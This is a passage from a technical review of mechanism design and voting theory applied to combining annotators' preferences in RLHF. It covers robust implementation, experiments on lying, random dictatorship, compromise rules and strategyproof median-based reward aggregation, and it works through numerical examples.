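| Expert | Beginner | High, delicate | 2 | 2 |
| Expert | Expert | High, half of each | 4 | 4 |

Experts always do better by telling the truth. A beginner gets 2 or 4 depending only on what the other worker reports, so a beginner who claims to be an expert leaves their own payoff unchanged and raises the other worker's by 2. Everyone claiming to be an expert is therefore a second equilibrium in dominant strategies, and the workers prefer it to truthful reporting. By Repullo's result, any mechanism that robustly achieves the principal's goal also has this equilibrium.

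A designer who knows how common each type is may be able to rule out the other equilibria. Whitmeyer shows that, with private values and independent types, payments can make honesty the only equilibrium if it was already strictly best on average. The method pairs a report by one person with a report by another. For each of the two, the designer takes 1 if the person made that report and 0 if not, then subtracts the probability that an honest person would make it. The designer multiplies the two results, scales the product up, adds it to one person's payment and subtracts it from the other's. If everyone else is honest, this adjustment averages to zero whatever a person reports. But the probabilities are the designer's estimates. If the designer puts the second report's probability at 50% when it is really 60%, and the scale is 20, the first person's choice of report changes their expected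 payment by 2 even when everyone else is honest.

### An experiment with labelled lies

Brown and colleagues tested whether people's dislike of lying could achieve what a robust mechanism in theory cannot. Their 159 subjects played the two-worker game at Texas A&M University in 2021. A third of them played the principal, who made no decisions and earned $5 if the mechanism identified both workers' types, $3 if it identified one and $1 if it identified neither, so a lie cost a real person money.

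The experiment had some workers type a statement such as "I am an expert" and others choose a neutral label such as "Option B". Some workers could also decline to state their type. This changed the game, because a beginner now did worse by lying than by telling the truth if the other worker declined.

| Labels | Option to decline | Beginners who were honest | Change in how often pairs played the workers' equilibrium |
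|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | No | 20% | (baseline) |
| Neutral | Yes | 27% | −11 points |
| Explicit | No | 65% | −39 points |
| Explicit | Yes | 51% | −38 points |

With neutral labels and no third option, both workers claimed to be experts 60.8% of the time. Explicit labels made this much less common and raised the principal's average payoff by $0.90 from $3.27, or by $0.77 with the third option. The 11-point effect of the third option alone was not statistically significant, but this is a weak test of whether people avoid dominated reports. Workers declined less than 5% of the time, so lying cost a beginner less than 10 cents on average.

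About a third of beginners still lied in the best condition. It is also unclear how far the result carries over to annotation. An annotator who marks the worse of two poems as better is misreporting a taste, which may feel less like lying than typing "I am an expert" does to a beginner who knows the statement is false.

### When interdependence is weak enough

Bergemann and Morris worked out when a mechanism can have only good equilibria, whatever people believe. Their test starts with every possible report and deletes those that could never be a best response, whatever a person believes about the others' types and which of the remaining reports they will send. It repeats this step until no more can be deleted. If only the truthful report survives, every equilibrium is truthful under every belief.

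In the public-good model of the last section, for example, if the others understate their signals by a total of D, a person's best report is their own signal plus γD. Signals lie between 0 and 1, so D is at most I − 1 in either direction, and no sensible person misreports by more than γ(I − 1). If everyone knows this about the others, nobody misreports by more than (γ(I − 1))², and each further round of this reasoning multiplies the bound by γ(I − 1) again. With three people and γ = 0.3, the largest possible misreport falls from 0.6 to 0.36 and is below 0.01 after ten rounds.

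The argument fails once γ reaches 1/(I − 1), which is 0.5 for three people. Someone with a signal of 0.9 who is certain the other two have 0.1 values the filter at 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 1. Someone with a signal of 0.2 who is certain the others have 0.8 also values it at 1. Bergemann and Morris construct such a belief for every signal, and under these beliefs no mechanism can separate people with different signals by what they want.

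Their general condition, the contraction property, requires that in any set of misreports people might consider possible, at least one person has a misreport whose direct effect outweighs anything the others' signals and misreports could contribute. When a single number summarises how everybody's signals affect a person's preferences, and raising that number always shifts those preferences in the same direction, the contraction property and strict ex post incentive compatibility are together sufficient for full implementation. They are also necessary if the outcome can depend on each person's report, and more complicated mechanisms do no better. The contraction property fails when people have identical interests (γ = 1), even though honesty is then an ex post equilibrium of any efficient rule.

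A designer who wants to rule out only bad *ex post* equilibria needs a much weaker condition, ex post monotonicity. The filter example has no such equilibria even at γ = 0.5. A report can be best at every combination of the others' signals only if the others' misreports always add up to the same total. If the others all have signals of 0 they cannot understate, and if they all have signals of 1 they cannot overstate, so that total must be zero and the best reply is the truth. The bad equilibria that remain depend on particular beliefs.

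With private values, the contraction property holds automatically. Repullo's example has private values but still has a bad equilibrium, because a beginner is indifferent between lying and telling the truth, so honesty is not *strictly* best. Voting has the same problem, since one vote usually doesn't change the outcome.

### Equilibria that people might reach

Requiring every equilibrium to be good would rule out most voting rules. When each voter has an ideal point and prefers outcomes closer to it on either side, the only strategyproof rules that meet this requirement let one person choose among all the outcomes the rule can produce. Velez and Brown (2026), in *Robust implementation in approximate payoff-monotone equilibrium*, relax the requirement by leaving out equilibria that experiments give little reason to expect. They count an equilibrium as plausible only if behaviour can come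 arbitrarily close to it while people send reports with higher average payoffs more often.

In a plausible equilibrium, people send a dominant report at least as often as any other. With eleven possible filter settings, each person therefore reports honestly at least one time in eleven. So the person who wants 7 will sometimes face one report of 2 and one honest report of 8. Reporting 7 then gives a setting of 7, while reporting 2 gives 2. This makes reporting 2 strictly worse on average than reporting 7, which rules out the equilibrium in which everybody reports 2.

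Velez and Brown proved that a direct mechanism has no plausible bad equilibria, for any common prior, if and only if its rule is strategyproof and non-bossy. A rule is non-bossy if nobody can change the outcome by misreporting without also changing their own welfare. Median voting satisfies this condition because a misreport that moves the median can only move it further from that person's ideal point. The two-worker rule violates it because a beginner's claim changes the other worker's job without affecting the beginner's own welfare.

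Under an older definition, a mechanism is non-bossy if no one can change what others receive without also changing what they receive themselves. This holds automatically when the only outcome is one shared model, because everyone receives the same thing. The welfare version also requires that people not be indifferent, since an annotator who never asks about tax law could change the model's answers on it for everyone else and lose nothing.

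Both versions can fail when there are payments. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid, so a losing bidder can raise the winner's price without paying anything. Velez and Brown analysed data from an experiment by Andreoni and colleagues (2007). When bidders knew each other's values, average revenue was 60.7 tokens, 7.4% above the second-highest value. When they knew only their own, it was 56.3, almost exactly the second-highest value. This fits the theory, in which a bidder who thinks any combination of values is possible risks winning at a loss by overbidding.

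The theorem assumes a shared prior, so it does not cover people who are certain of something false, like group 1 when it believed that group 3 did not exist. The lying experiment also casts some doubt on the model of behaviour. If people were equally likely to choose any of the reports that paid the same, half of the beginners in the baseline would have lied, but about 80% did. However, the guarantee for non-bossy rules only requires people to send dominant reports some of the time.

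### Groups that lie together

A group may gain by lying even where no individual can. Bierbrauer and Hellwig describe ten people who must decide whether to build something that costs 4 each. Seven of them value it at 3 and three value it at 10, for a total of 51 against a cost of 40. The mechanism approves the project if reported values cover the cost, and it sets payments so that honesty is a dominant strategy. If everybody reports honestly, everybody pays 4 and the seven lose 1 each. If all seven report 0, the reported total falls to 30, nothing gets built and nobody pays. No single member could have blocked the project alone, and none has a reason to switch back to honesty, because one honest report would raise the total only to 33.

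*Robustly Coalition-Proof Incentive Mechanisms for Public Good Provision are Voting Mechanisms* (Bierbrauer and Hellwig, 2016) proves that a rule that treats everybody alike and resists such groups whatever people believe must be a vote. For a yes-or-no project, the decision can depend only on how many people favour the project, not on how strongly anyone feels about it. Everyone must pay the same amount, which can depend only on the decision. Suppose the rule built the project when the seven opponents reported a value of 3 but not when they reported 0. The seven would then all report 0. Similarly, if a supporter's report of 10 counted for more than a report of 5, supporters with a value of 5 would all report 10.

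This reduces social welfare. When three people value the project at 10, it is worth building only if at least four of the other seven value it at 3, and we can't tell from a vote whether they do. The same problem arises when everybody shares one trained model, as in the Pell Grant example. The threshold need not be a majority, so a developer who knew that supporters cared more could require fewer votes, but would then be relying on that estimate.

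The proof assumes that groups can use what their members know about everyone's beliefs, which is generous to the groups. But Bierbrauer and Hellwig report a similar result for large populations when a group's plan must be attractive to its members whatever they believe. They do not allow members to pay each other, and such payments could let groups undermine some voting rules too.

### Wrong expectations about what others will do

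All of these equilibria assume that people correctly predict how others will behave. *Mechanism Design without Rational Expectations* (Rubbini, 2023) shows that dropping this assumption seldom lets a designer achieve more if the designer wants one definite rule.

In Rubbini's example, a buyer and a seller each name a price, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's is higher. The buyer's value and the seller's cost are each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If each trader thinks the other picks a price uniformly at random from that range, a buyer with value v bids 2v/3 and a seller with cost c asks 2c/3 + 1/3. The resulting rule is not Bayesian incentive compatible, since a buyer with value 0.5 would gain by acting like one with value 0.75. So the designer has implemented a rule that the usual theory forbids, but only while everybody makes the same mistake. A buyer who sees how such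 sellers behave bids 2v/3 + 1/9 instead. With v = 0.5 and c = 0.1, the seller asks 0.4 and the buyer's bid rises from 0.33 to 0.44, so they now trade when they wouldn't have before.

Rubbini proves that full implementation of a single rule still requires Bayesian incentive compatibility under any theory of behaviour that, for each type, allows some solution in which that type would not gain by imitating another. Many theories in which people's expectations are wrong meet this condition. The exceptions include some models in which people neglect what others' actions reveal, or project their own tastes onto others, because such people may fail to notice a lie that would benefit them. The requirement is also weaker if the designer accepts several rules, since each type then needs only one acceptable rule under which honesty is best for that type.

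In Rubbini's paper, the designer still knows what people believe about each other's types. People there are mistaken about how others will act, whereas group 1 was mistaken about who else was voting.

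## Voting rules without payments

A developer who pays annotators a flat rate has to rely on the voting rule to get honest reports. Very few voting rules make honesty a dominant strategy when people can have any preferences, and economists know which rules these are.

### Dictators and lotteries

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that a voting rule is strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship, in which one voter's favourite always wins. Their theorem has three conditions:

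- There is a finite set of at least three options, and each of them wins for some set of votes.
- Voters may have any ranking of the options.
- The rule always picks a single option, without randomising.

So the developer in the three-group example could not fix the problem by replacing Borda with another rule that gives more than one group a say, because under any such rule a group can sometimes gain by lying. This result depends on its conditions, though. Majority voting between two options is strategyproof. So is taking the median in the safety-filter example, because someone whose ideal setting is 7 cannot prefer 2 to 5.

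Randomising helps a little. A random dictatorship draws one voter, with probabilities fixed in advance, and chooses that voter's favourite. Voters have no reason to lie, because their report matters only if they are drawn. Aanund Hylland proved in 1980 that no other kind of rule achieves this, even if voters can report how strongly they feel. As Dutta, Peters and Sen state it in *Strategy-proof cardinal decision schemes* (2007), the theorem assumes that there are at least three options, voters maximise expected utility, each voter has a single favourite, and an option that is everybody's favourite wins for certain. Dutta, Peters and Sen (2008) corrected their own proof, which they could complete only with an extra condition, such as that an option everybody ranks last never wins.

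An example shows why the rule can't use strength of feeling. Voter A values options x, y and z at 1, 0.6 and 0, and voter B values them at 0, 0.6 and 1. If a fair coin flip picks the dictator, each voter expects 0.5, although both would prefer y for certain. Suppose the developer therefore chooses y whenever the voters name x and z as favourites and both value y above 0.5.

Now suppose B's favourite is really y, and B values x at 0. Random dictatorship between x and y would give B 0.5. By claiming to prefer z and to value y at 0.6, B gets y for certain, which is worth 1. To remove this incentive to lie, the rule would have to choose y for certain when B honestly names it as the favourite, which gives A 0.6. But then A could claim to value y at only 0.4, restore the lottery between x and y, and get 0.8. Hylland's theorem implies that no further adjustment can remove all such incentives unless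 it fixes in advance the probability that each voter decides.

Random dictatorship can be very wasteful. Dutta and colleagues describe 1,000 voters who each have a different favourite but share the same second choice, which never wins. Letting the rule return a set of options does little to widen the range of strategyproof rules. For at least four voters and four options, *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences under Conditional Expected Utility* (2026) shows that the strategyproof rules that respect unanimity are lotteries over rules that are each controlled by at most two voters. The same body of theory leads to a limit on strategyproof RLHF, which the next section covers.

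### Letting behaviour depend on beliefs

Börgers and Smith (2014), in *Robust mechanism design and dominant strategy voting rules*, observe that the usual argument for strategyproof voting combines two demands. The first is that the designer should assume nothing about what voters believe about each other, which is sensible because organisations often choose a voting rule long before they know where they will use it. The second is that voters' behaviour should depend only on their preferences, not their beliefs, which keeps voting simple and predictable. Börgers and Smith keep the first demand but drop the second, so voters' behaviour may depend on their beliefs.

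Their rule, random dictatorship with compromise, works as follows:

1. Each voter submits a ranking of all the options and a set of options they would accept.
2. The rule finds the options that every voter accepts.
3. It draws a voter at random, with probabilities fixed in advance.
4. If there are options that everybody accepts, the one that the drawn voter ranks highest wins. If there are none, the drawn voter's overall favourite wins.

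Jobst Heitzig and Forrest Simmons introduced a nearly identical rule in 2012. Voters lose nothing by ranking honestly, since a voter's ranking matters only if the rule draws that voter. They also lose nothing by accepting their own favourite, so their only real decision is which other options to accept.

In the example, A can accept x and y while B accepts z and y. Then y wins for certain and each gets 0.6. If either withdrew y, the outcome would revert to random dictatorship and each would get 0.5 on average, so neither wants to withdraw it.

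A's decision is harder if B's favourite might be y. If it is, B accepts y anyway, and A would do better to refuse it, because random dictatorship would give A x half the time and y the other half, for an average of 0.8. Suppose A assigns this probability p, and otherwise expects B to be the voter described above, who accepts y. Accepting y gives A 0.6 either way. Refusing it gives an average of 0.5(1 − p) + 0.8p = 0.5 + 0.3p. So A should accept y if p is below one third.

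A can always accept only x. Then either B accepts x too and x wins for certain, or the rule turns into random dictatorship. So whatever A believes, A never expects less than under random dictatorship. Börgers and Smith prove that as long as no voter is certain to be the dictator, the rule has an equilibrium in which nobody expects less than under random dictatorship on any finite type space, and some people expect more on some of them. Nobody can gain where everyone shares a favourite, for example. The rule also has an equilibrium in which nobody accepts a second option and nothing improves, which they exclude by assuming that voters take a compromise when everyone's preferences are common knowledge and all of them would gain.

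The rule is consistent with Bergemann and Morris's theorem because the theorem covers only rules that fix one outcome for each profile of preferences. With this rule, the same preferences can lead to y under some beliefs and to a lottery between x and z under others.

### When the beliefs are wrong

The improvement is in expected utility, calculated with each voter's own beliefs. If A accepts y and B's favourite turns out to be y, A gets 0.6 instead of 0.8. This can happen even when A's beliefs are accurate. If p really is 0.2, A gains 0.1 with probability 0.8 and loses 0.2 with probability 0.2, for an average gain of 0.04. But if A believes p is 0.2 when it is really 0.6, A still accepts y and loses 0.08 on average.

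Börgers and Smith prove that no other rule can match random dictatorship after the fact in every case and beat it in some, provided that people's behaviour does not depend on how an economist writes down their beliefs. Suppose some rule gives A and B option y, so that the chance of x winning falls from one half to zero. Replace B with someone who likes y best, hates x, is nearly indifferent between y and z, and knows A's preferences and beliefs. A still expects the old B and behaves as before. The new voter can keep x from winning by copying the old B's report, and will do that or something about as effective. So A gets little more than 0.6, when random dictatorship would have given 0.8. The proof depends on a voter whose beliefs exclude the truth, which is the error a developer would want protection from.

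If both voters are wrong about each other, both can do worse than under random dictatorship. Suppose there is a fourth option, w, and that A values x, w, y and z at 1, 0.9, 0.6 and 0, while B values w, x, y and z at 1, 0.9, 0.6 and 0. They nearly agree, and random dictatorship would give each of them 0.95 on average. But suppose each is certain that the other's favourite is z and that the other would settle for y. If each then accepts only y besides their own favourite, y wins and both get 0.6.

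Economists call this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. Nakada, Nitzan and Ui (2025), in *Robust Voting under Uncertainty*, give the example of voters who all support a two-thirds majority rule for an amendment. Some want the amendment and believe that more than two thirds of voters agree with them. The rest oppose it and believe that more than two thirds oppose it too. Everyone favours the rule, but the two groups' beliefs can't both be true. Nakada and colleagues therefore judge voting rules by a single set of possible distributions for all voters, rather than by each voter's own beliefs.

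Even so, the compromise rule limits the damage from wrong beliefs better than Borda does. When group 1 misreported under Borda because it thought group 3 was missing, group 2 lost its favourite through no choice of its own. Under the compromise rule, voters who accept only their favourite get at least what random dictatorship would have given them, whatever mistakes the others make. Voters who also accept another option can end up with less.

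The drawback of this protection is that a single voter can block any compromise. If 100 annotators each accept an option independently with probability 0.95, the chance that all of them accept it is 0.6%. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) reports a related drawback of requiring agreement, though its experiment tested the effect on training and not on incentives. Fine-tuning on ratings with full consensus reduced a model's toxicity score by 0.039, compared with 0.158 for majority vote and 0.146 for picking one rating at random.

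### Limiting how far people must reason

The compromise rule also requires voters to make difficult guesses about each other's beliefs. Suppose A thinks that B's favourite is y with probability 0.2, and that if B prefers z, B accepts y with probability s. Accepting y then changes A's expected utility by 0.8 × s × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.2, so A should accept only if s is above one half. A has to estimate s by guessing what B believes about A's preferences, because B's decision depends on those beliefs.

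Börgers and Li (2019), in *Strategically Simple Mechanisms*, look for mechanisms that avoid this regress. They call a mechanism strategically simple if people can find their best choice using only their first-order beliefs, which are their beliefs about other people's preferences, and certainty that the others will not choose a dominated strategy. Every strategyproof mechanism is strategically simple. The double auction that Wilson favoured is not, because a seller's best price depends on what the buyer will bid, which depends on what the buyer believes about the seller.

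Many voting rules are strategically simple. For example, one annotator could shortlist two outputs and the others could choose between them by majority vote. The voters have a dominant strategy, and the annotator who draws up the shortlist only needs to think about what the voters prefer. Börgers and Li show that in any strategically simple voting rule, for any given set of rankings, one person in effect decides the outcome if nobody uses a dominated strategy. Who that is may change with the rankings. So no strategically simple voting rule always maximises the sum of utilities.

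The shortlisting rule gives one person a special role. For two voters and three options, Börgers and Li found exactly one strategically simple rule that treats both voters alike. Option a is the default, and each voter can either vote for a or cast a strong or weak vote for one of the other two options, b or c.

| Votes | Winner |
|---|---|
| At least one vote for a | a |
| Both for b, or both for c | The option they agree on |
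| Strong vote for one, weak vote for the other | The option with the strong vote |
| Strong votes for b and c | a |
| Weak votes for b and c | b |

Voters who rank the default last should normally cast a weak vote, and those who rank it second a strong one. Only someone with the ranking c, b, a has a reason to exaggerate. Suppose this person values c, b and a at 1, v and 0. If the other voter votes for b, a weak vote for c leads to b, worth v. A strong vote leads to c if the other's vote is weak and to a if it is strong. So exaggerating is better if the chance that a supporter of b votes weakly is greater than v. This chance depends only on whether supporters of b rank c or a second, not on what they believe.

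A wrong belief about this can still do harm. If the exaggerator meets a supporter of b whose second choice is a, then a wins even though both prefer b. Börgers and Li calculate that if utilities and beliefs are uniformly distributed, the rule still does better than dictatorship on average, for both the sum of the two utilities and the lower of the two. They do not know whether similar rules exist for more than two voters or more than three options, and they do not consider lotteries.

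### Too many outputs to list

All of these rules require people to rank options or mark the ones they accept, which no annotator can do for every possible output of a language model. A continuous range of options does not necessarily avoid the theorems. Dutta and colleagues note that random dictatorship remains the only possibility when the set of options is convex with at least two dimensions and preferences are continuous and strictly convex with a single peak.

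Random dictatorship is fairly easy to apply to language models. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) observes that a pretrained model already resembles a random dictatorship. It produces text roughly in the proportions found in its training data, as if it picked an author at random, with more weight on people who wrote more.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows how to build one deliberately. The paper assumes that each person's utility from an output is a weighted sum of known features, and that each query asks the model to choose between two outputs. A model's value to each person then depends only on its impact, the average change in those features compared with choosing at random. Any average of achievable impacts is achievable, at least in the limit. A developer can therefore train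 a single model that gives each person the same expected utility as drawing an annotator at random and deploying that annotator's ideal model.

Under the same assumption, holding a separate majority vote on each query is also strategyproof. The developer doesn't have to ask about every query, because the weights a person reports imply a vote on each one. Hylland's theorem doesn't apply here because the assumption restricts preferences so that nobody can care about how the answers to different queries fit together.

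Compromises should often exist in this setting. Suppose A and B want opposite answers to two kinds of question. Getting their way on the first kind is worth 3 to A and 1 to B, and getting their way on the second is worth 1 to A and 3 to B. Random dictatorship gives each of them 2 on average, while a model that follows A on the first kind and B on the second gives each 3.

To use Börgers and Smith's rule, the developer would need a way to describe what each person accepts and a way to search for something everybody accepts. For the description, *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) adapts approval voting to a continuous space of policies by measuring the volume of a set of policies instead of counting options. An annotator might then accept the 10% of policies, by volume, that they like best.

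*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model for the search, both to predict how much each person would like an unseen text and to write a text that maximises the utility of a group's least satisfied member. Its guarantees assume the model does both perfectly. In a trial, the method condensed 100 US residents' opinions on abortion into five statements and matched each of another 100 people to one of them. In this second group, 84 people felt "excellently" or "exceptionally" represented. But finding five statements for five blocs of people is easier than finding one that everybody accepts. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) adds that simply prompting a language model lets it shape which options people consider, and proposes searching for the statement token by token.

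If the search misses an acceptable output, the rule falls back on random dictatorship, so nobody is worse off than they would be under random dictatorship alone. But if the system wrongly predicts that someone would accept an output, that person loses the veto that protected them. The developer could restore the veto by showing annotators the proposed compromise and letting each one refuse it. Annotators could still misreport beforehand to influence which compromise the system proposes, and their decision to accept it would still depend on what they believe about everyone else.

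## Taking the median of learned rewards

A developer who already fits reward models could fit a separate one to each annotator's comparisons and then combine the models, instead of asking annotators to rank every output. Averaging the models would encourage annotators to exaggerate. Suppose three annotators put weights of −1, 0.2 and 1 on how formal an answer is. If the third pretends to have a weight of 5, the mean rises from 0.07 to 1.4, but the median stays at 0.2.

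### From one scale to many features

Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, considered people with single-peaked preferences, who each have an ideal point on a line and like options less the further they lie from it in either direction. Suppose a rule depends only on people's ideal points, treats everybody alike and never picks an option when everybody prefers another. Moulin proved that such a rule is strategyproof exactly when it is a generalised median, which is the median of the n people's reported ideal points and n − 1 numbers fixed in advance by the designer. In the safety-filter example, where the ideal settings are 7, 8 and 9, setting both fixed numbers to 10 gives 9, the strictest setting anybody wants. Setting one to 0 and the other to 10 gives the ordinary median, 8.

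*Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) explains that, on a line, these rules also keep groups from gaining by lying together. When preferences have other shapes, voters can sometimes gain by lying, and *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules* (2026) studies how much they would need to know about each other to do so without risk.

A reward model has many features, and the usual extension takes the median weight on each one separately. Suppose a model can set formality and length independently, each anywhere from −1 to 1. Annotator A has weights (2, −1) on the two features, B has (−1, 2) and C has (−1, −1). The medians are (−1, −1), so the model sets both features to −1, which gives A and B a reward of −1 each and C a reward of 2. If A and B both claim weights of (2, 2), the model sets both features to 1 and they get 1 each. This weakness is known, and *On the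 Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (2021) notes that the coordinate-wise median is strategyproof for individuals but not for groups. The agreement between A and B is fragile, because if B keeps to it, A can get 3 by reporting its true weight on length.

The result also depends on how the developer describes the outputs. With the same three annotators, a developer who takes medians of the weights on the sum and difference of the two features gets a combined reward with weights of 0.5 on formality and 0.5 on length. The reward now favors increasing both features instead of decreasing them, although nobody's preferences have changed. *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location* (2020) lists theorems showing that, in two dimensions, the acceptable strategyproof rules are medians along some pair of axes, but the theorems leave the choice of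 axes open. A neural network's internal representation has no obvious set of axes.

### Annotators who imitate somebody else

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) brought the median to RLHF. In its model, every output has d known features, and annotator i's reward is a weighted sum of them with private weights θ_i. Each of k annotators compares n pairs of outputs chosen in advance, and their answers follow the Bradley–Terry model. An annotator can lie only by picking a false set of weights and answering as an honest person with those weights would, so the model excludes annotators who look at their own answers afterwards and flip a few.

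Two earlier methods reward such lies. Pessimistic Social Welfare maximises a cautious estimate of total reward. Suppose output a has features (½, ½) and output b has (¾, 0), while annotator 1 has weights (1, 0) and annotator 2 has (0, 1). With honest reports and plenty of data, a wins with a total reward of 1 against ¾ for b, and annotator 1 gets ½. If annotator 1 pretends to have weights (1, −1), the reported total for a falls to ½, b wins, and annotator 1 gets ¾. The same lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, which maximises the reward of the worst-off annotator, when annotator 2's weights are (½, ½).

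A single liar can do much more damage than this. Suppose there are eleven annotators and no weight can exceed 1. Ten of them put a weight of 0.1 on a feature that only output a has, so a is worth about 1 in total. Output b is worth 0.01 to the eleventh annotator and nothing to the rest, but it is strong in a feature that nobody cares about. If the eleventh annotator claims to put a weight of 1 on that feature, this outweighs the other ten, so b wins and total welfare falls from about 1 to 0.01.

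### The price of exact strategyproofness

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, a strategyproof method with k annotators can achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible welfare, or 1% with 100 annotators.

For methods that don't randomise, the proof treats training as voting. Each output has its own feature, so annotators can rank the outputs in any order. Each annotator values their favourite at 1, their second choice at just under 1 and everything else at almost nothing. A strategyproof training method is then a strategyproof voting rule, and by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem it must either be a dictatorship or ignore all but two outputs. Suppose the dictator's favourite is everybody else's last choice, and the dictator's second choice is everybody else's favourite. With k annotators, the dictator's favourite has a total value of about 1, while the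 second choice has a total value of nearly k. A rule limited to two outputs does even worse when neither is among anybody's top two choices.

The argument about randomised methods is weaker, at least in the March 2025 version of the paper. It considers k annotators with different favourites and the same second choice, and it assumes that every strategyproof lottery mixes dictatorships with rules limited to two fixed outputs. But a developer could also pick one annotator at random and toss a coin between that person's two favourite outputs. No annotator gains by lying under this rule, and in the paper's example it gets about half the best welfare, not 1/k. It does badly when the shared choice is everybody's third. The result for deterministic methods is firmer, but it is further from practice because language models randomise.

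### The pessimistic median

Their own algorithm has four steps:

1. Fit weights to each annotator's comparisons separately.
2. Draw a confidence set around each fit, large enough to contain the weights the annotator reported with high probability.
3. Pick one set of weights from each confidence set and take the median for each feature. Do this for every possible selection, which gives a set of possible medians.
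4. Train the model whose reward is highest under the least favourable weights in that set.

The algorithm avoids the 1/k limit under the extra assumption that a model can set the average level of each feature independently of the others. The averages that models can reach then form a box, or hyperrectangle. For any weights, the best model maximizes each feature with a positive weight and minimizes each feature with a negative weight. If the developer knew everybody's weights exactly, the algorithm would therefore amount to a majority vote on each feature, and honesty would be a dominant strategy.

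In practice, the developer has to estimate the weights, which brings back a small incentive to lie. Suppose formality can range from −1 to 1, and the fitted weights are again −1, 0.2 and 1, each accurate to within 0.3. The median could then be anything from −0.1 to 0.5. Since its sign is uncertain, the pessimistic choice is a formality of 0. The middle annotator would have preferred 1. By answering like someone with a weight of 0.6, they move the range to between 0.3 and 0.9, get a formality of 1 and gain 0.2. A middle annotator with a true weight above 0.3 would have got a formality of 1 without lying, so no lie of this kind gains more than the margin of error here.

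Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that such exaggeration cannot reduce welfare because it only protects the correct sign. That is true in this example, but if the first annotator's weight were −4, informal answers would give higher total welfare, and the same exaggeration would move the model away from them.

### How much a lie could gain

Their theorem bounds the gain in general. With probability at least 1 − δ, a lie gains annotator i no more than a constant times

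κ_i × √((d + log(k/δ))/n),

whatever the other annotators report. Here d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons per annotator and k is the number of annotators. The logarithm is usually small, so the bound is of order κ_i√(d/n).

The remaining symbol, κ_i, measures how poorly annotator i's comparisons cover the models that training might produce. Let z be a model's average features, and let x be the difference in features between the two outputs in a pair. Σ_i is the average of xxᵀ over the pairs that annotator i sees, and κ_i is the largest value of √(zᵀΣ_i⁻¹z) over all possible models. If features vary independently across the pairs, zᵀΣ_i⁻¹z is the sum of each feature's z² divided by its average squared difference. Suppose the features are formality and length, with average squared differences of 1 and 0.01. The square root is then 1 for a model with features (1, 0)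 and about 10 for one with features (1, 1).

Guarantees about a trained model's quality usually require good data only on the best model. A guarantee about honesty requires good data on every model in the box, because it has to hold whatever the other annotators report, and their reports could lead to any of those models. If the others are honest, the data only needs to cover the model that honest reports would produce. When annotator i's comparisons barely vary in length, the margin of error on the length weight is wide. With length differences a tenth as large, a margin of 0.3 becomes 3, and an annotator with the deciding vote on length could gain by exaggerating any weight below 3. Annotators' answers don't affect κ_i, which depends only on which pairs the developer shows them.

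The internal representation of a language model can have thousands of dimensions. With 4,096 features and 200 comparisons per annotator, √(d/n) is about 4.5. If features run from −1 to 1 and the reachable averages fill that box, κ_i is at least √d/2, or 32, so the product is at least about 145. If θ_i has length at most 1, the best and worst possible models differ by at most 128 in value to any annotator. So even with the constant set to 1, the bound is larger than the largest gain any annotator could make.

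Even with only 15 features, the bound is loose. The product is at least 0.53 and the largest possible gain is about 7.7, but the constant contains a factor of 2 + e^R + e^(−R), where R is the largest reward an output can have. Here R can be as high as 3.9, which makes the factor about 50 and the bound about 27. Each annotator would have to make at least about 2,400 comparisons before the theorem ruled out even the largest gain. The true gain from lying may still be tiny, as in the formality example, but the theorem cannot establish that with realistic amounts of data. Kleine Buening and colleagues also note that every RLHF method in this setting loses welfare of order √(d/n) in the worst case, so having many features is a problem for all of these methods, including the median.

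### How much welfare the median loses

If everybody is honest, the shortfall from the best average welfare is, with high probability, of order

√(d/k) + k√(d/n),

ignoring logarithms and multiplying k√(d/n) by a coverage measure for the best model only. The √(d/k) covers the gap between the median and the mean of people's weights, and the k√(d/n) covers errors in estimating those weights.

For a fixed n, adding annotators reduces √(d/k) but increases k√(d/n). If both terms have the same constant and coverage is 1, their sum is smallest with four annotators when each makes 200 comparisons, whatever d is. With 2,387 annotators and 15 features, each annotator would have to make more than 85 million comparisons to bring k√(d/n) below 1.

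This part of the bound is probably too loose. The proof replaces the true weights with estimates one annotator at a time and adds up k possible movements of the median. But a median cannot move further than the largest change in any of its inputs, as in the formality example, where three margins of 0.3 gave a margin of 0.3. The factor of k also remains when all annotators have identical preferences, even though extra annotators would then only add more data.

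The √(d/k), by contrast, is too optimistic. It comes from a lemma stating that the median of many people's weights approaches their mean, which holds if the weights are spread symmetrically around the mean, but not in general. In the Pell Grant example, the median weight on mentioning the grant is −1 and the mean is 1.2. With more annotators, the median settles on −1, so the chatbot leaves the grant out and average welfare stays 1.2 too low, however much data the developer collects. In the abstract of the version published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, Kleine Buening and colleagues still describe the algorithm as converging to the optimal policy as annotators and samples increase. That requires the median and mean weights to have at least the same sign for every feature that matters.

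A median also ignores strength of feeling, so a slightly unrepresentative pool of annotators can reverse the model's behavior. Suppose 51% of users have a weight of 3 on formality and 49% have −1. The median is 3, and formal answers are best on average. If the annotator pool has those shares reversed, the median is −1 and the model becomes as informal as possible, although the pool's mean is still about 1. The welfare bound excludes this error by assuming that the annotators represent the population.

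### When features are tied together

The box assumption is the hardest to defend for language models. An answer can't be both very short and very thorough, and a model that learns to cite sources will probably also become more formal. Suppose the only outputs are again a, with features (½, ½), and b, with (¾, 0). Three annotators have weights (1, 1), (0.4, 0.3) and (2, 0.3). The medians are (1, 0.3), so b wins by 0.75 to 0.65. The first annotator prefers a, and can get it by reporting a weight of 0 on the first feature. The medians become (0.4, 0.3), and a wins by 0.35 to 0.30. The median on each feature is as hard to manipulate as before, but the annotator can now give up influence over the first feature to get more of the second.

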